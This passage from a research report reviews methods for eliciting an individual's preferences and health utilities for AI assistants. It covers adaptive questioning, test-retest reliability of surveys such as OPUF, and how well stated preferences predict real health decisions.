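Toubia and colleagues tested adaptive questions on live respondents. Their program picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about a person's preferences overall, rather than about a particular decision. In an online experiment, 125 people made 16 choices between gambles, which took about three minutes on average. The resulting estimates predicted what these people said they would pay for eight other gambles more accurately than a standard method did for 128 other people. The standard method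 didn't use other respondents' answers to estimate each person's preferences, so the advantage may have come from hierarchical Bayes, which does, rather than from the choice of questions.

A second comparison, on choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, separates the two. Toubia and colleagues used hierarchical Bayes for both groups, and 20 adaptive questions predicted people's answers as well as 75 fixed ones. Adaptive selection therefore saved many questions, at least for a model that describes each person with only two numbers.

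### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues don't use a prior from other people, so their method starts with the same assumptions about an unusual user as about anyone else. They asked people to compare possible results of a heart transplant system on six attributes, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. In one pair, Option A gained 9.7 years per donor and gave transplants to 62.6% of patients from disadvantaged communities, while Option B gained 10.4 years and gave transplants to 57.2% of those patients. Users could also say that a pair was too close to call.

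They use the additive model, without which the number of questions could grow exponentially. For example, suppose options have 20 attributes, each either good or bad, and every option has exactly ten good ones. There are 184,756 such options, and none is at least as good as another on every attribute, so knowing that the user prefers good to bad doesn't help to rank them. If the user's opinion of one option reveals nothing about the others, an assistant might have to ask about nearly all of them. With a weighted sum, the assistant only has to learn 20 weights. The formal proof covers a related problem, finding the option with the highest total utility for two people.

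The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the program tracks all the weights that fit the user's answers. In the earlier example of spending limits, a user who prefers the £50 limit to the £10 limit must give questions a weight above 0.22. If they also prefer it to the £200 limit, the weight must be below 0.73. With six attributes, each answer cuts away part of the space of possible weights, and the program chooses pairs that cut through the center of what is left.

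These cuts can become less effective when the remaining space is small, so the program moves to the second phase after at most 30 questions. This phase uses a list of millions of imaginary results, built so that the user's favorite has the same proportions as their weights. The user compares results from a small random sample until the program can rank them. The program then removes every result that the ranking shows to be worse than the best one in the sample, and repeats this until few remain. This phase limits the average number of questions needed for a given precision, but the main guarantee assumes the user answers without errors.

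Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey. They needed 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Zilberstein and colleagues excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so the results describe people who are more patient than many users of AI assistants.

Each person then compared ten new pairs, and their personal weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers. Accuracy rose to 80.0% when the researchers left out pairs that people found too close to call, and to 93.6% when they also didn't count errors on pairs whose predicted utilities differed by less than 0.1. People don't always repeat their own choices, so even a perfect model of someone's values would predict some answers wrongly.

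Accuracy varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. But with ten pairs per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points, so we can't tell for whom the weights worked badly. An assistant would need many more test questions to tell whether the weights work badly for its own user.

Thirteen people had also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and the earlier answers, and asked them to predict the same test answers. The models got 65% to 73% right, or 72% to 79% when they also received the person's estimated weights. Predictions from the weights alone were 82.3% correct. That is only 4 more correct answers out of 130 than the best language model result, so it doesn't show that language models are worse, but the explanations clearly didn't give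 them an advantage. Two of the three models, GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, were small, and a stronger model might make better use of the explanations.

### Language models that ask the questions

A language model can ask about anything a user mentions, while the methods above need a list of attributes in advance. It doesn't necessarily know which question to ask next. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, compared several ways of asking up to five questions about how a user likes an answer written, such as with humor or with formal definitions. They scored the final answers on a scale where 0% means no knowledge of the user and 100% means complete knowledge. These are the ranges across four subjects:

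| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 18–31% |
| Language model trained by trial and error to ask | 55–76% |
| No questions, average preferences of other users | 72–82% |
| Statistical model that chooses the questions | 77–87% |

The statistical model learns which preferences go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, its next question is about formal definitions. It has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language models. Using the average user's preferences, without asking any questions, scored within four to six points of the statistical model. Choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question compared with choosing them at random, so most of the benefit came from knowledge of other people. All of the users were simulated, and their answers were more consistent than real users' answers would be. The prompted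 language model had no data on other users, and newer ones may generate better questions.

Xu and colleagues used the stored answers of real people in the United States and Britain to questions about religion, politics and other social issues. Their system chose from 131 questions and stopped after 8.1 on average, with 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that all the answers would have given. An older adaptive method reached at most 42.2%. The difference between the two methods was only 1.65 percentage points in accuracy, which suggests that the whole improvement from personalizing was only about three points. In the survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs, the system stopped after a quarter of the questions with 62.5% of the improvement.

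Other systems divide the work between a language model and a calculation. In *GUIDE* (2026), a language model helps write the questions, and the program asks the one that should most reduce uncertainty about how the user would rank the options. Its evidence so far comes from simulated choices between investment portfolios. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs of AI answers for a user to compare, and skips pairs that the user's past choices already settle. For example, if a programmer has shown how much clarity they will give up for more accurate code, the method doesn't need to ask them to compare two answers when one is much less clear and barely more accurate, even if the language model's prediction of their preference is uncertain.

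Researchers have also tried to train the language model to choose the next question itself. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a model that learned to imitate a program that picks the most informative question. The skill didn't carry over to tasks left out of training, so for now it seems safer to leave the calculation to a separate program when a user brings a new kind of problem.

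Su, Liu and Hu (2026) found in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* that open conversation, a possible alternative to discrete choice questions, revealed little about people's decisions. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the transcripts. It got 40.0% right, no better than the 40.7% from always guessing the most common answer. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored and fixed follow-up questions in their interviews, accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

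The interview transcripts with tailored follow-ups helped GPT-5 guess people's personality types. But for 85% of the wrong predictions, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives. Someone may talk at length about loyalty and honesty without saying which they would sacrifice for the other, whereas a discrete choice question asks them to choose between the two.

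The way an assistant asks may also change the answers. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) used adaptive comparisons to measure how much weight language models give to total harm versus harm to the worst-off. In a disaster-relief scenario, the models tended to favor the lowest total harm when the search started at that end, and gave more weight to the worst-off when it started at the other. Search procedures have a similar effect on human utilities. An assistant can check for this effect by running a second search from the opposite end.

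*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on dilemmas. Some first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported values towards more personal concerns. An assistant should therefore ask its trade-off questions before it discusses a decision with the user, and record which answers came after such a discussion.

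## Do people give the same answers twice?

An assistant that stores a user's answers assumes the user would give much the same answers again. If the arthritis patient values life with arthritis at 0.90 today and 0.75 in two weeks, with no change in their life, the advice depends on which day the assistant asked. Most retests in health economics check whether a group's average is stable. The most direct test of whether one person's values are stable used OPUF, the online survey that produces a value set for a single respondent.

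### How the survey builds a value set

In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) asked people in Germany to value health states using a version of the survey. The states came from the EQ-HWB-S, a questionnaire with nine dimensions, including pain, mobility, loneliness and anxiety. Each dimension has five levels, so there are almost two million possible states. Nobody could value them all, so the survey asks about the parts of a state and combines the answers with the additive model.

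Respondents first rank the worst levels of the nine dimensions, from worst to least bad. Going from the worst to the best level of the top-ranked dimension counts as 100 points, and respondents rate the same improvement in each of the other eight against it. These ratings are the swing weights. Respondents then rate the three levels in between on each dimension from 0 (as bad as the worst level) to 100 (as good as the best).

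The last step, anchoring, puts everything on the scale from being dead to full health. Respondents choose between being dead and the worst possible state, which has the worst level on every dimension. They then rate the one they prefer on a scale where 0 is the other option and 100 is having no problems.

Suppose, to keep the sums short, that there were only three dimensions, and someone gave pain a weight of 100, mobility 80 and loneliness 20. Pain then has half of the total weight. If the person rates moderate pain at 60, it takes away 40% of what pain can take away, so moderate pain on its own covers

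0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

of the distance between no problems and the worst state. If the person prefers the worst state to being dead and places it at 20, its utility is 0.2. The whole distance is 0.8, and moderate pain has a utility of 1 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.84. If the person would rather be dead, and places being dead halfway between the worst state and no problems, the worst state has a utility of −1. The distance is now 2, and the utility of moderate pain falls to 0.60. A single answer about death therefore rescales every other value.

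### Two weeks later

Moolla and colleagues invited all 330 respondents to take the survey again after two weeks, and 257 did. The analysis covers 220 of them, 73 from the general public and 147 with diabetes or a rheumatic disease.

| Comparison | Agreement between the two surveys |
|---|---|
| Most important dimension | 42% chose the same one |
| Choice between the worst state and being dead | 83% chose the same one (kappa 0.64) |
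| Anchoring value | ICC 0.12 |
| Ranking of all health states | Correlation 0.26 |
| Group's average loss of utility from each problem | Differed by 0.004 on average |

The group values agree closely. The difference of 0.004 is a twentieth of the average loss of utility, which was 0.08. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as they did for the six invented people in the first table of this report.

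The personal values are much less consistent. 42% of respondents put the same dimension first both times, compared with the 11% expected if they had picked one of the nine at random. Only 36% gave two rankings with a significant positive correlation. That test is strict, because with nine items the correlation has to reach about 0.6 or 0.7, so some of the others may have kept a roughly similar order. The ratings of the levels in between were also unstable, and Moolla and colleagues classed 70% of those ICCs as poor, using a cutoff of 0.40, which is more lenient than Koo and Li's 0.5.

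Two figures in the table are lower than expected from the rest of the data. People who prefer death give the worst state a negative value and everyone else gives it a positive one, so if 83% make the same choice both times, the ICC would normally be well above 0.12. Even two strangers' rankings of health states should correlate more strongly than 0.26, because both people would put a state with a few mild problems above one with many severe problems. If their weights were random and their level ratings were in a sensible order, the correlation would typically be about 0.7. Some people may have misread the scales, or the researchers may have calculated these two figures in a way that makes them hard to compare with the others.

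Some respondents were careless, since 24 of the 220 reported a different level of education the second time. Patients were less consistent than the general public. They were older on average, and they may have answered with their own symptoms in mind, which can change within two weeks, faster than people adapt to illness.

### Misread questions

In *How well do participants understand the questions asked* (2025), Peasgood, Devlin and colleagues had 27 British adults think aloud while completing the same survey. Eighteen misunderstood at least one task so badly that their answers couldn't reflect their preferences. Fifteen did so when rating the levels and 13 in the anchoring task. Nobody had a misunderstanding that serious about the choice between the worst state and being dead, which was also the question that people in Germany answered most consistently.

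Some participants rated their current health instead of the problem they were supposed to imagine. Others read the scale backwards. Three used the swing weights to show how likely an improvement was, and one of them thought it unlikely that someone could go from using a wheelchair to "suddenly being 25 again".

A person who reads the scale one way in the first survey and the other way in the second will seem to have reversed their values. So part of the poor agreement in Germany probably comes from the survey rather than unstable values. If a person misreads the scale the same way both times, their answers will look reliable, but the assistant will store the opposite of what they meant.

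### Retests of the older methods

The standard gamble, the time trade-off and the discrete choice experiment have longer records of repeat testing. Kharroubi, Beyh and colleagues (2020) repeated standard gambles with people at a university in Beirut after three to four weeks (*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*). Xie, Wu and Chen (2022) interviewed members of the Chinese public twice, two weeks apart (*Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*). Purba (2018) describes similar interviews about 20 days apart (*Quality of Life Measurement and Its Application in Indonesia*). Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues (2011) asked Dutch patients, clinicians and laypeople to value the outcomes of complicated pregnancies, and repeated some questions 3 to 16 days later (*Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*).

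| Study | Method | People | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharroubi and colleagues | Standard gamble | 21 | ICC 0.67 |
| Xie and colleagues | Time trade-off | 162 | ICC 0.96 |
| Xie and colleagues | Discrete choice | 162 | 76% identical, kappa 0.53 |
| Purba | Time trade-off | 226 | ICC −0.16 to 0.81, depending on the health state |
| Purba | Discrete choice | 226 | 72.5% identical |
| Bijlenga and colleagues | Time trade-off | About 70 | ICC 0.46 |
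| Bijlenga and colleagues | Discrete choice | About 70 | Kappa 0.25 |

These results vary too much to support a single figure for any method. In the Dutch study, agreement on the time trade-off alone ranged from 0.24 among clinicians to 0.74 among patients. Participants found the discrete choices easy and the time trade-off difficult, yet the discrete choices had the lowest agreement. But an ICC and a kappa aren't on the same scale, and the retest included only a handful of choices. Moolla and colleagues cite other discrete choice experiments with kappas between 0.49 and 0.78.

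Young people answering without an interviewer were less consistent. Crump, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, surveyed American teenagers and a few younger children online, and 103 of them answered again a week later. The standard gamble, the time trade-off and a rating scale all scored between 0.20 and 0.40 on a measure where 0 is random and 1 is perfect agreement.

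Steady averages can again hide large individual changes. In Beirut, the average utility moved by only 0.009, but 6 of the 21 people reversed the order of the two worst states when they ranked them. In Indonesia, the average rose by 0.04, but 6% of the time trade-off answers moved by 1.0 or more, for example from 0.7 to −0.3. People in Indonesia also repeated most of their discrete choices, but the group's weights still shifted towards mobility and usual activities in the second round.

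### Mild and severe states in one ICC

Kharroubi and colleagues calculated their ICC of 0.67 from 168 pairs of answers, eight from each person, about health states that ranged from mild to very severe. Pooling answers across states raises the ICC because the formula counts the difference between mild and severe states as true variance.

Suppose people's true values for any one state have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the error in each answer is also 0.15. The ICC for that state is

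0.15² / (0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.50

Now suppose the researchers pool many states, whose average values have a standard deviation of 0.30. The ICC becomes

(0.15² + 0.30²) / (0.15² + 0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.83

By Koo and Li's labels, the method has gone from the bottom of "moderate" to "good", although nobody has answered more consistently.

Purba avoided this by calculating a separate ICC for each of the 86 health states in the Indonesian study. About a quarter were below 0.40. Many of these figures are very rough because they come from about 20 people each. A state that nearly everyone values at 0.9 can also have a low ICC even if people's answers barely change. But the separate ICCs are closer to what an assistant needs. A high pooled ICC shows that people reliably value a mild state above a severe one, which is of little help to the arthritis patient, whose decision depends on whether one state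 is worth slightly more or less than 0.85.

### The error in one person's answer

Pooling doesn't distort the typical error of an answer, as long as the standard deviation and the ICC are calculated from the same answers. In the example above, the error is 0.21 × √0.50 for a single state and 0.37 × √0.17 for the pooled states, both of which come to 0.15.

For the standard gamble, take the ICC of 0.67 from Beirut and assume that the answers have a standard deviation of 0.25. The typical error is

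0.25 × √(1 − 0.67) = 0.144

The difference between two sessions contains the errors of both, so 95% of the differences caused by noise alone fall within

1.96 × √2 × 0.144 = 0.40

If the arthritis patient says 0.90 now and 0.55 next month, the assistant can't conclude that anything has changed.

People report their own present health more precisely than this. In *Comparison of the EQ-5D-3L and EQ-5D-5L instruments*, a study of patients having part of a knee replaced, the smallest change that exceeded measurement error on the EQ-5D-5L, the newer questionnaire, was 0.133 for an individual patient and 0.009 for the group. Saying how bad one's knee is today is easier than saying what risk of death one would accept to be rid of the problem.

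An error of 0.144 also affects advice based on a single session. If the patient's true utility is 0.90, they should refuse the treatment, but about 36% of sessions would give a utility below 0.85, and the assistant would then recommend the treatment. This figure is rough because the error probably varies between health states. Xie and colleagues found that agreement depended on how severe the state was.

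### Six choices, repeated for two weeks

Two sessions can show that an answer changed, but more are needed to see a pattern. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. People completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs each over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people wouldn't recognize them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

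People changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. They were less stable when the features were evenly split, when a person considered more features, and when the person took longer to decide.

Stable values can produce this pattern too. In the earlier example of the shopping assistant, the logit model predicted that the user would choose arrangement A over B 69% of the time. The chance of getting the same answer twice is then

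0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57

So this user would contradict themselves 43% of the time even if their values stayed the same. If they preferred one option strongly enough to choose it 95% of the time, they would contradict themselves only about 10% of the time. A different answer to a close choice is therefore weak evidence that their values have changed. Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare unless the pairs were equally difficult.

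Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and checked whether the models from different sessions made the same predictions. They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features at first and even fewer later |
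| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then used fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights |

The dividing lines are medians, so about half of the people would count as unstable on each measure even if everyone were very consistent. The two measures also overlap, since someone who answers erratically will produce a different model each time. The groups are useful for comparing people, but they don't show how many people have unstable values.

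The researchers trained a model on each person's choices and tested it on that person's other choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. They also trained a single model, based on the old language model GPT-2, on all participants' pooled answers. It made more errors than the personal models in all four groups, including the least stable one.

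### Why choices can't separate noise from learning

For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed after the training session. If these people's answers had been equally random throughout, a model of their choices should have been as inaccurate after one day as after ten. The decline in accuracy suggests that their answers changed in some way.

Repeating the survey doesn't show why a person's answers changed. Suppose the user of the shopping assistant first weighs both the number of questions and the unwanted spending, and a week later always picks the arrangement with less unwanted spending. They may have realized that interruptions don't bother them, or they may be tired of the survey and have found a quick way through it. The choices are the same in both cases, so a model fitted only to the choices can't distinguish between the two explanations, however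 many sessions it covers.

Keswani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the people who used fewer and fewer features. These people's early choices are a better guide if they were getting tired, but their later choices are better if they were learning what they cared about. People who kept using many features might not have formed a preference yet, or might think a decision about a kidney deserves that much thought. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices. An assistant can do this by asking "You used to avoid interruptions. Has that changed?", although it would still have to decide whether to follow the user's earlier or later choices.

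The choices were about strangers, and people may answer more consistently when they choose for themselves. Two weeks is also short compared with the years someone might use an assistant.

### Whether there is a settled value to find

The ICC formula assumes that each person has a true value and that each answer is that value plus some error. Keswani and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, among others, for a different view, that people largely construct their preferences while they decide. On this view, the arthritis patient puts together an answer of 0.90 from whatever comes to mind, perhaps last night's pain or a relative's operation, rather than recalling a stored number. On another day they think of something else.

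Lenert and colleagues found a gap of 0.10 to 0.15 between two search procedures, which fits well with the view that people construct their answers when asked. If that view is right, the average of ten sessions may not match anything the patient wants.

Even if people construct their preferences as they choose, they may eventually settle on them. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Hoeffler and Ariely on how people may start with a complicated way of choosing and simplify it with experience, until their choices reflect a well-formed preference. The participants who came to rely on fewer features could be an example, unless they were just tired. Reflection may also help people settle on their preferences. According to Peasgood and colleagues, the personal utility survey began as a face-to-face interview meant to make people deliberate, and the online version had no interviewer. Moolla and colleagues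 call for a retest with an interviewer, which would help to show whether deliberation makes personal values steadier.

Practice alone may not be enough, since Lenert's volunteers showed the same gap when they repeated the task. Someone who answers 0.90 both times may also be repeating the first answer out of habit or memory.

The retests are consistent with a view between these two, that people have firm general values but work out the details when asked. Most people gave the same answer both times about whether the worst state was better or worse than death, and they rarely changed their answers to lopsided kidney choices. Answers changed most on close comparisons and exact numbers. If this view is right, an assistant could rely on a user's clear preferences and treat the second decimal place of a number they give as partly a product of the question.

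### Making answers more reliable

Repeating the questions works best when a preference is clear. Suppose the arthritis patient's true utility is 0.70, well below the treatment's 0.85. A single session with an error of 0.144 would give the wrong advice about 15% of the time, and averaging four independent sessions would reduce that to 2%. If the true utility is 0.90, four sessions reduce the risk only from 36% to 24%, and getting it below 5% would take more than 20 sessions. But the patient would then lose only 0.05 in utility from wrong advice, rather than 0.15. These figures hold only if asking again doesn't change the answers, and in Indonesia the average rose in the second round.

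Consistency checks catch some bad answers. In each round of the German survey, about a fifth of respondents rated a worse level of some problem above a better one. Only 23 people did this in both rounds, so a failed check may be a reason to discard a session but not to give up on the user. Passing the check doesn't make the other answers reliable, however. Moolla and colleagues excluded the people who failed it and still found that most of the level ratings agreed poorly between rounds.

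Interviewers probably help people give the same answers twice, but the evidence is indirect. The high figures from China came from face-to-face interviews and the low ones from American teenagers came from an unassisted survey, but the two studies differed in many other ways. Purba reports that retraining the Indonesian interviewers reduced the share of interviews flagged for poor quality from 59% to 3%. This shows that the interviewers followed the instructions better, but it doesn't show that respondents would repeat their answers. *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* describes interviewer support as essential for completing the personal utility survey. With that support, 60 of 61 participants gave usable answers, but nobody took the survey twice.

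The evidence on showing people their contradictions comes from a small part of the think-aloud study. When participants rated a worse level above a better one, a warning appeared to check that they were sure. Some people corrected their ratings. Of those who stayed confused about the direction of the scale, five stopped and asked for help, and four ignored the warning and carried on. A fixed warning isn't enough for everyone, but an assistant could answer the five who asked and follow up with the other four in plain words: "You rated severe pain as better than mild pain. Did you mean that?"

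The assistant could also show a person their contradictory answers from different days and ask which one still seems right, allowing "neither" as a reply. It should keep the original answers along with any corrected one. A person who has just seen a contradiction may change an answer only to appear consistent, and the next retest would then make their values look more stable than they are.

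## Do the measured values predict what people choose?

A user can give the same survey answers twice and still choose differently when the decision is real. The arthritis patient might refuse a 15% risk of death in every survey and then sign up for the treatment. There is fairly good evidence that a person's measured values predict their other survey answers, mixed evidence that they predict real decisions, and very little evidence on whether advice based on them leaves the person better off.

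### Other answers in the same survey

Researchers usually check this by holding back some of a person's choices and predicting them from the rest of their answers. In the pilot of *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, the personal value sets predicted participants' choices between health states with 80% accuracy. Moolla and colleagues cite another British study of the same method in which accuracy was 78%. The personal weights in the heart transplant survey were about as accurate, at 75.8%.

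Random guessing between two options would be right half the time. The group's average values would do better, because nearly everyone prefers slight pain to severe pain. If half of the pairs are that easy, a model that gets all of those right and only 56% of the others scores 78%. To show that personal values improve the predictions, researchers have to test the group's average values on the same pairs.

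The person's own consistency also limits the score. In the Chinese retest, people repeated 76% of their discrete choices after two weeks. This doesn't mean that 76% is the most a model could achieve. Someone who picks A over B nine times out of ten repeats the choice only 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 90% of the time. In general, if q is the chance of picking the preferred option and all pairs are equally hard,

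repeat rate = q² + (1 − q)²

A repeat rate of 76% gives a q of 0.86, so a perfect model would be right 86% of the time. If people were instead certain about some pairs and chose at random for the rest, the limit would be 76%. The real limit is probably in between. If the British respondents were about as consistent as the Chinese ones, at least 14 of the 22 percentage points of error came from the respondents' inconsistency rather than their value sets.

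De Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019), in *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, compared a group model with more personal ones. About 2,500 Dutch adults each made 16 choices about either flu vaccination or screening for colorectal (bowel) cancer. Halfway through, an extra question imitated the decision that people their age face in real life, and the researchers predicted the answer from the other 16. The score is the average probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. The ranges cover three versions of the survey:

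| Prediction | Flu vaccination | Colorectal screening |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | 52–57% | 80–84% |
| Weights adjusted for personal characteristics, plus a personal leaning for or against | 82–94% | 91–97% |
| Always guessing "yes" | 61–66% | 92–93% |

For flu, the personal model predicted choices far better than the group model, which did worse than always guessing "yes". For screening, so many people said yes that even the personal model could improve little on that guess.

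In the most accurate flu model, the largest weight was on whether the person had been vaccinated the year before, followed by the strength of their personal leaning and their general attitude to vaccination. The vaccine's effectiveness and side effects mattered much less, so the improvement doesn't mean that the researchers had measured each person's trade-offs well. An assistant that knew whether someone had been vaccinated the year before might have predicted many of these answers without asking about trade-offs.

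### Real decisions about health

A later study, *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2020), compared 377 people's survey answers about flu vaccination with what they then did. The study's model predicted 91% of the decisions correctly, but 49 people (13%) acted differently from what they had stated.

Two reviews pool studies that compare predicted choices with actual ones. They report sensitivity, which is how often the model was right about people who accepted a service, and specificity, which is how often it was right about people who declined. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 34% across six studies. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments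 in health-related research*, found 89% and 52% across ten studies.

These percentages make the predictions look more useful than they are. In the studies that Quaife and colleagues pooled, models predicted 75% of 844 decisions correctly, but 76% of the decisions were to accept, so predicting "accept" every time would have been slightly more accurate.

The newer figures are a small improvement on that. If 76 out of 100 people accept a service, a model with the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found would correctly predict 68 acceptances and 12 refusals. That makes 80 correct predictions, compared with 76 from predicting that everyone accepts. However, 8 of the model's 20 predicted refusals would be wrong, so an assistant that never mentioned services it expected the user to decline would fairly often leave out one the user would have accepted.

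Zhang and colleagues also count the 2019 Dutch survey as a comparison with real choices, although its extra question was hypothetical. When they left out three studies that shared an author, sensitivity fell to 85% and specificity to 39%. With those figures, the model would correctly predict the choices of 74 people out of 100, two fewer than always guessing "yes".

Zhang and colleagues publish counts for each study, which allow the same comparison one decision at a time. This table leaves out the 2019 survey. The last column shows how often always guessing the more common decision would have been right.

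| Decision | People | Predicted correctly | Always guessing the more common decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands | 377 | 87% | 65% |
| Preventive treatment for tuberculosis, Canada | 204 | 83% | 75% |
| Mouthpiece for sleep apnoea, France | 138 | 62% | 56% |
| Breathing machine for sleep apnoea, France | 138 | 64% | 59% |
| Colorectal screening, Netherlands | 568 | 90% | 92% |
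| Lifestyle programme for diabetes, Netherlands | 54 | 74% | 76% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination for newborns, Netherlands | 247 | 80% | 84% |
| Chlamydia test, United Kingdom | 111 | 81% | 96% |
| Talk about alcohol with a pharmacist, Thailand | 162 | 55% | 73% |
| Heart check in a pharmacy, Scotland | 133 | 43% | 71% |

The survey predictions were better in only four of the ten cases. The flu figure is 87% here because it counts as errors the 49 people who didn't do what they had said they would. The colorectal study's figure is 90%, but its model identified only three of the 48 people who didn't attend screening.

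The last column is a demanding comparison because it assumes knowing in advance which decision will be more common. In Scotland, the survey predicted that 109 of the 133 people would have the heart check, and 39 did. A pharmacy planning a new service couldn't have known that most people would decline. But an assistant often knows what most people do, or what this user did last time, so its questions are worth the user's time only if they lead to better predictions than that knowledge alone.

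These tests also leave out the exchange rates between attributes, which are the numbers an assistant needs most. None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed checked them against real behaviour. A model may correctly predict that someone will get a flu vaccine and still be badly wrong about how much protection they would give up to avoid a sore arm.

There is more evidence outside health on whether people pay what they say they would. Quaife and colleagues cite three meta-analyses of these studies, in which the typical gap between hypothetical and real behaviour ranged from 25% to 300%. The user of the shopping assistant would accept £2.50 a month in unwanted spending to avoid one question a week. If that answer were 25% to 300% too high, the true figure would be between £2 and about 60p.

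### Accurate shares and wrong individuals

A survey can predict how many people will choose something without predicting who will. If 61 out of 100 people get vaccinated, a model that gives everyone a 61% chance is exactly right about the total but gives no information about which people will do it. The Dutch flu survey came close to this case. In the version with three options per question, the group model predicted that 57% would say yes, and 61% did, but its score for individuals was 52%.

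Some real-world tests check only the overall share of people who choose an option. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of births in rural Tanzania that predicted 57% of women would deliver at home, and 61% did. That is close enough to plan how many midwives and beds a district needs, but it isn't evidence that the survey could be used to advise a particular woman.

The totals can be wrong as well. A Dutch survey predicted that 59% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its high quality of care. Only 22% went there, and most chose hospitals nearer home. Individual errors didn't cancel out, because many patients cared more about the journey than the survey suggested.

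### When behaviour is the worse guide

A wrong prediction doesn't show whether the survey or the later decision was closer to what the person wanted. After the 2020 flu study, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues interviewed people whose actions hadn't matched their answers. Planning, practical barriers, support from others, attitudes and intentions all played a part. If someone wanted the vaccine but never booked it, the prediction failed even though their answer may have been accurate. An assistant that treated not booking as a preference would stop reminding them about the vaccine, when it could have booked the appointment for them.

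In other cases, the real decision involves things the survey left out. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in Singapore in which the models underestimated how many women would choose an epidural during childbirth. One possible reason is that calm people underestimate how pain or fear will affect them. In a Dutch study of childhood vaccination, the views of partners, parents, friends and doctors influenced mothers far more than the features of the vaccine did. A survey that describes only the vaccine will miss their influence, and so will an assistant that uses the same questions.

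The assistant therefore needs to know why the prediction failed. It could ask, "You said you wanted the flu vaccine this year. Did you change your mind, or did it not fit into your week?" The assistant could then tell the two cases apart if the user answers frankly.

### Advice from a patient's own utilities

The hardest thing to show is that people are better off when an adviser uses their measured values. Decision aids explain patients' options and help them choose. Researchers have often studied these aids in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. According to *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy*, blood-thinning drugs cut that risk by about 65% in suitable patients but make major bleeding more likely. The best choice depends partly on how a patient feels about strokes, bleeding and taking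 the drug.

An invented example shows how an adviser could calculate it. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of a stroke in the coming year, which the drug reduces to 1.75%, and the drug adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a major bleed. For this patient, a stroke would lower the utility of the year by 0.6 and a bleed would lower it by 0.3. The net benefit of the drug is

0.0325 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0135

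If taking the drug every day and worrying about bruises lowers utility by 0.02, the patient is better off without it.

How much an error affects this advice depends on which utility it is in. The Beirut retest implied a typical error of about 0.14 in one standard-gamble answer. An error of that size in the utility of a stroke changes the result by less than 0.005, because few patients have a stroke in any year. In the burden of taking the drug, the same error counts in full, because every patient who takes the drug has that burden, and it is ten times the whole net benefit. An assistant should therefore ask mostly about outcomes that are certain or very likely, even when they seem minor compared with a stroke.

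To test such advice, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the patients, give the others ordinary advice, and later compare how well their lives had gone by their own standards. The trials have mostly had other aims. *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomized trial of a computer program meant to help doctors and patients with atrial fibrillation decide together. *Impact of a patient decision aid on care among patients* reports another trial, in which the share of patients receiving appropriate treatment improved by 12 percentage points more with the aid than without it after three months, but this advantage had disappeared by twelve months.

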